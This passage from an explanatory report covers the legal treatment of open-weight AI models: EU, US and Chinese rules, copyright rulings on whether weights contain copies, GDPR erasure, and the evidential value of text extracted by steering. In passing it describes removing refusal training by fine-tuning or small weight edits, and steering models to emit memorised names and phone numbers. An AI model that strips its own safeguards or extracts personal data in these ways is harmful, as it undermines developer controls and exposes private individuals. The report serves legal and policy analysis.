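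A separate agreement does include companies that publish open weights. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. These measures could improve how companies decide whether to release a model, but they have little effect on what others do with it afterwards.

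### Rules in the European Union and China

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to open-weight models but places lighter duties on some of their developers. Article 53 normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this requirement, but must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

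The exemption does not apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. This is difficult to achieve for an open-weight model with refusal training alone.

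Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission would therefore have the most influence before release.

People who remove refusals mostly fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Suppose that training a 70-billion-parameter model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Recording activations for 256 prompts of 100 tokens each therefore takes about

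256 × 100 × 2 × 70 billion ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations,

which is more than 500 million times below the threshold. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much someone has added to a model, but a poor measure of how much they have changed its safety.

China's main rules on generative AI apply to services rather than weights. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, and stop the generation of illegal content when they discover it. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there. A Chinese developer that runs a chatbot must make the chatbot comply, but the measures give it no control over anyone abroad who downloads and edits the weights.

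TC260-003, a 2024 document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, calls for a refusal rate of at least 95% on a set of questions that a service should decline. A model could pass this test and then lose nearly all its refusals after a small edit to the weights, so testing refusals alone is a limited check.

### Whether weights contain copies

Memorised text raises a different legal problem. If a court treats the weights as a copy of a protected work, everyone who downloads the model may be making another copy, and the developer and the hosting site may be distributing them. In November 2025, two courts reached apparently opposite conclusions on whether weights are such a copy.

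In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled on nine German song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, argued that the models contained the lyrics, and the court agreed. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, and held that a work can be fixed in a model's weights even though it exists there only as numerical values. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply because it covers copies made to analyse works, not lasting copies inside the model.

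In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI had published, was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and never had. Getty had dropped its main claim about training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and argued instead that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can in principle be an infringing copy.

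The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court delivered it, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

The courts disagree partly because the facts before them differed. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics almost unchanged, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the model stored no photographs. A language model that recites most of a novel would be a harder case under the English reasoning than Stable Diffusion was. In a 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office similarly treated the status of weights as dependent on whether the model has memorised substantial protected expression.

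A developer can reduce its legal risk by limiting memorisation before release, for instance by removing duplicates from the training data. Output filters help a hosted service avoid reproducing memorised text, but they don't change what the weights contain.

### Personal data and erasure

What a model contains also matters under European data protection law. If the weights hold information about identifiable people, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the weights, and those people may have a right under Article 17 to have their data erased. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, although their outputs may contain it.

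The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a more cautious view in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

For a hosted model, those means are mostly prompts. For an open-weight model, they plausibly include steering and fine-tuning, because both are cheap and anyone can try them. The same weights could therefore count as anonymous inside a company with strict access controls and as personal data after release. In Marchyok and colleagues' experiments, steering made some models output more of the real names and phone numbers from their training data.

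Erasure after release is even harder. A developer could apply unlearning and publish a new version, but the old one would remain in circulation. The old version still contains the data, and some methods recover knowledge from the new version by comparing it with the old one. Under Articles 17 and 19 of the GDPR, a developer may have to tell others about the erasure, as far as is reasonable or possible. The developer would often not know whom to tell, because people can download weights anonymously and copy them to many sites.

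Businesses that run the downloaded model would usually be responsible for their own use of personal data. Thousands of organisations could therefore have to respond to requests to remove personal data, and most of them have no way to remove an individual fact from a model.

### What text obtained by steering would prove

If a model reproduces a protected passage only when someone steers it, this could be good evidence that the passage is in the weights, because a general steering vector holds far too little information to supply a long text. The evidence would be weak if someone had fitted the vector to that passage, since the vector might then carry the text itself. An expert witness would need to explain how the vector was made and, ideally, show that it does not produce the passage in a similar model trained without it.

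Length matters too. If a model that has never seen a passage gives each correct token a probability of 0.3, its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is

0.3⁵⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻²⁷,

which practically rules out guessing. For five tokens, the chance is about 0.2%, so a few matches would be unsurprising in thousands of attempts.

Personal data are often short, so coincidence is a bigger problem. Imagine that a model generates 200,000 random seven-digit phone numbers and that 3,000 real numbers were in its training data. There are 10 million possible numbers, so the expected number of matches is

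200,000 × 3,000 / 10,000,000 = 60,

even if the model has memorised nothing. A match between a number and the right person's name would be much stronger evidence.

Proof that a passage is in the weights would not settle who is responsible for reproducing it. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers partly because simple prompts were enough to produce them. If a passage appears only after someone changes the model's activations, the developer has a better argument that this person caused the reproduction. That argument is weaker if the claim is that the weights themselves are a copy, because steering only reveals text they already contained.

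Failing to extract a text by steering would prove much less than succeeding, since a different vector, prompt or round of fine-tuning might work. For now, rights holders have little reason to rely on steering, because ordinary prompts have extracted far longer passages than steering has.
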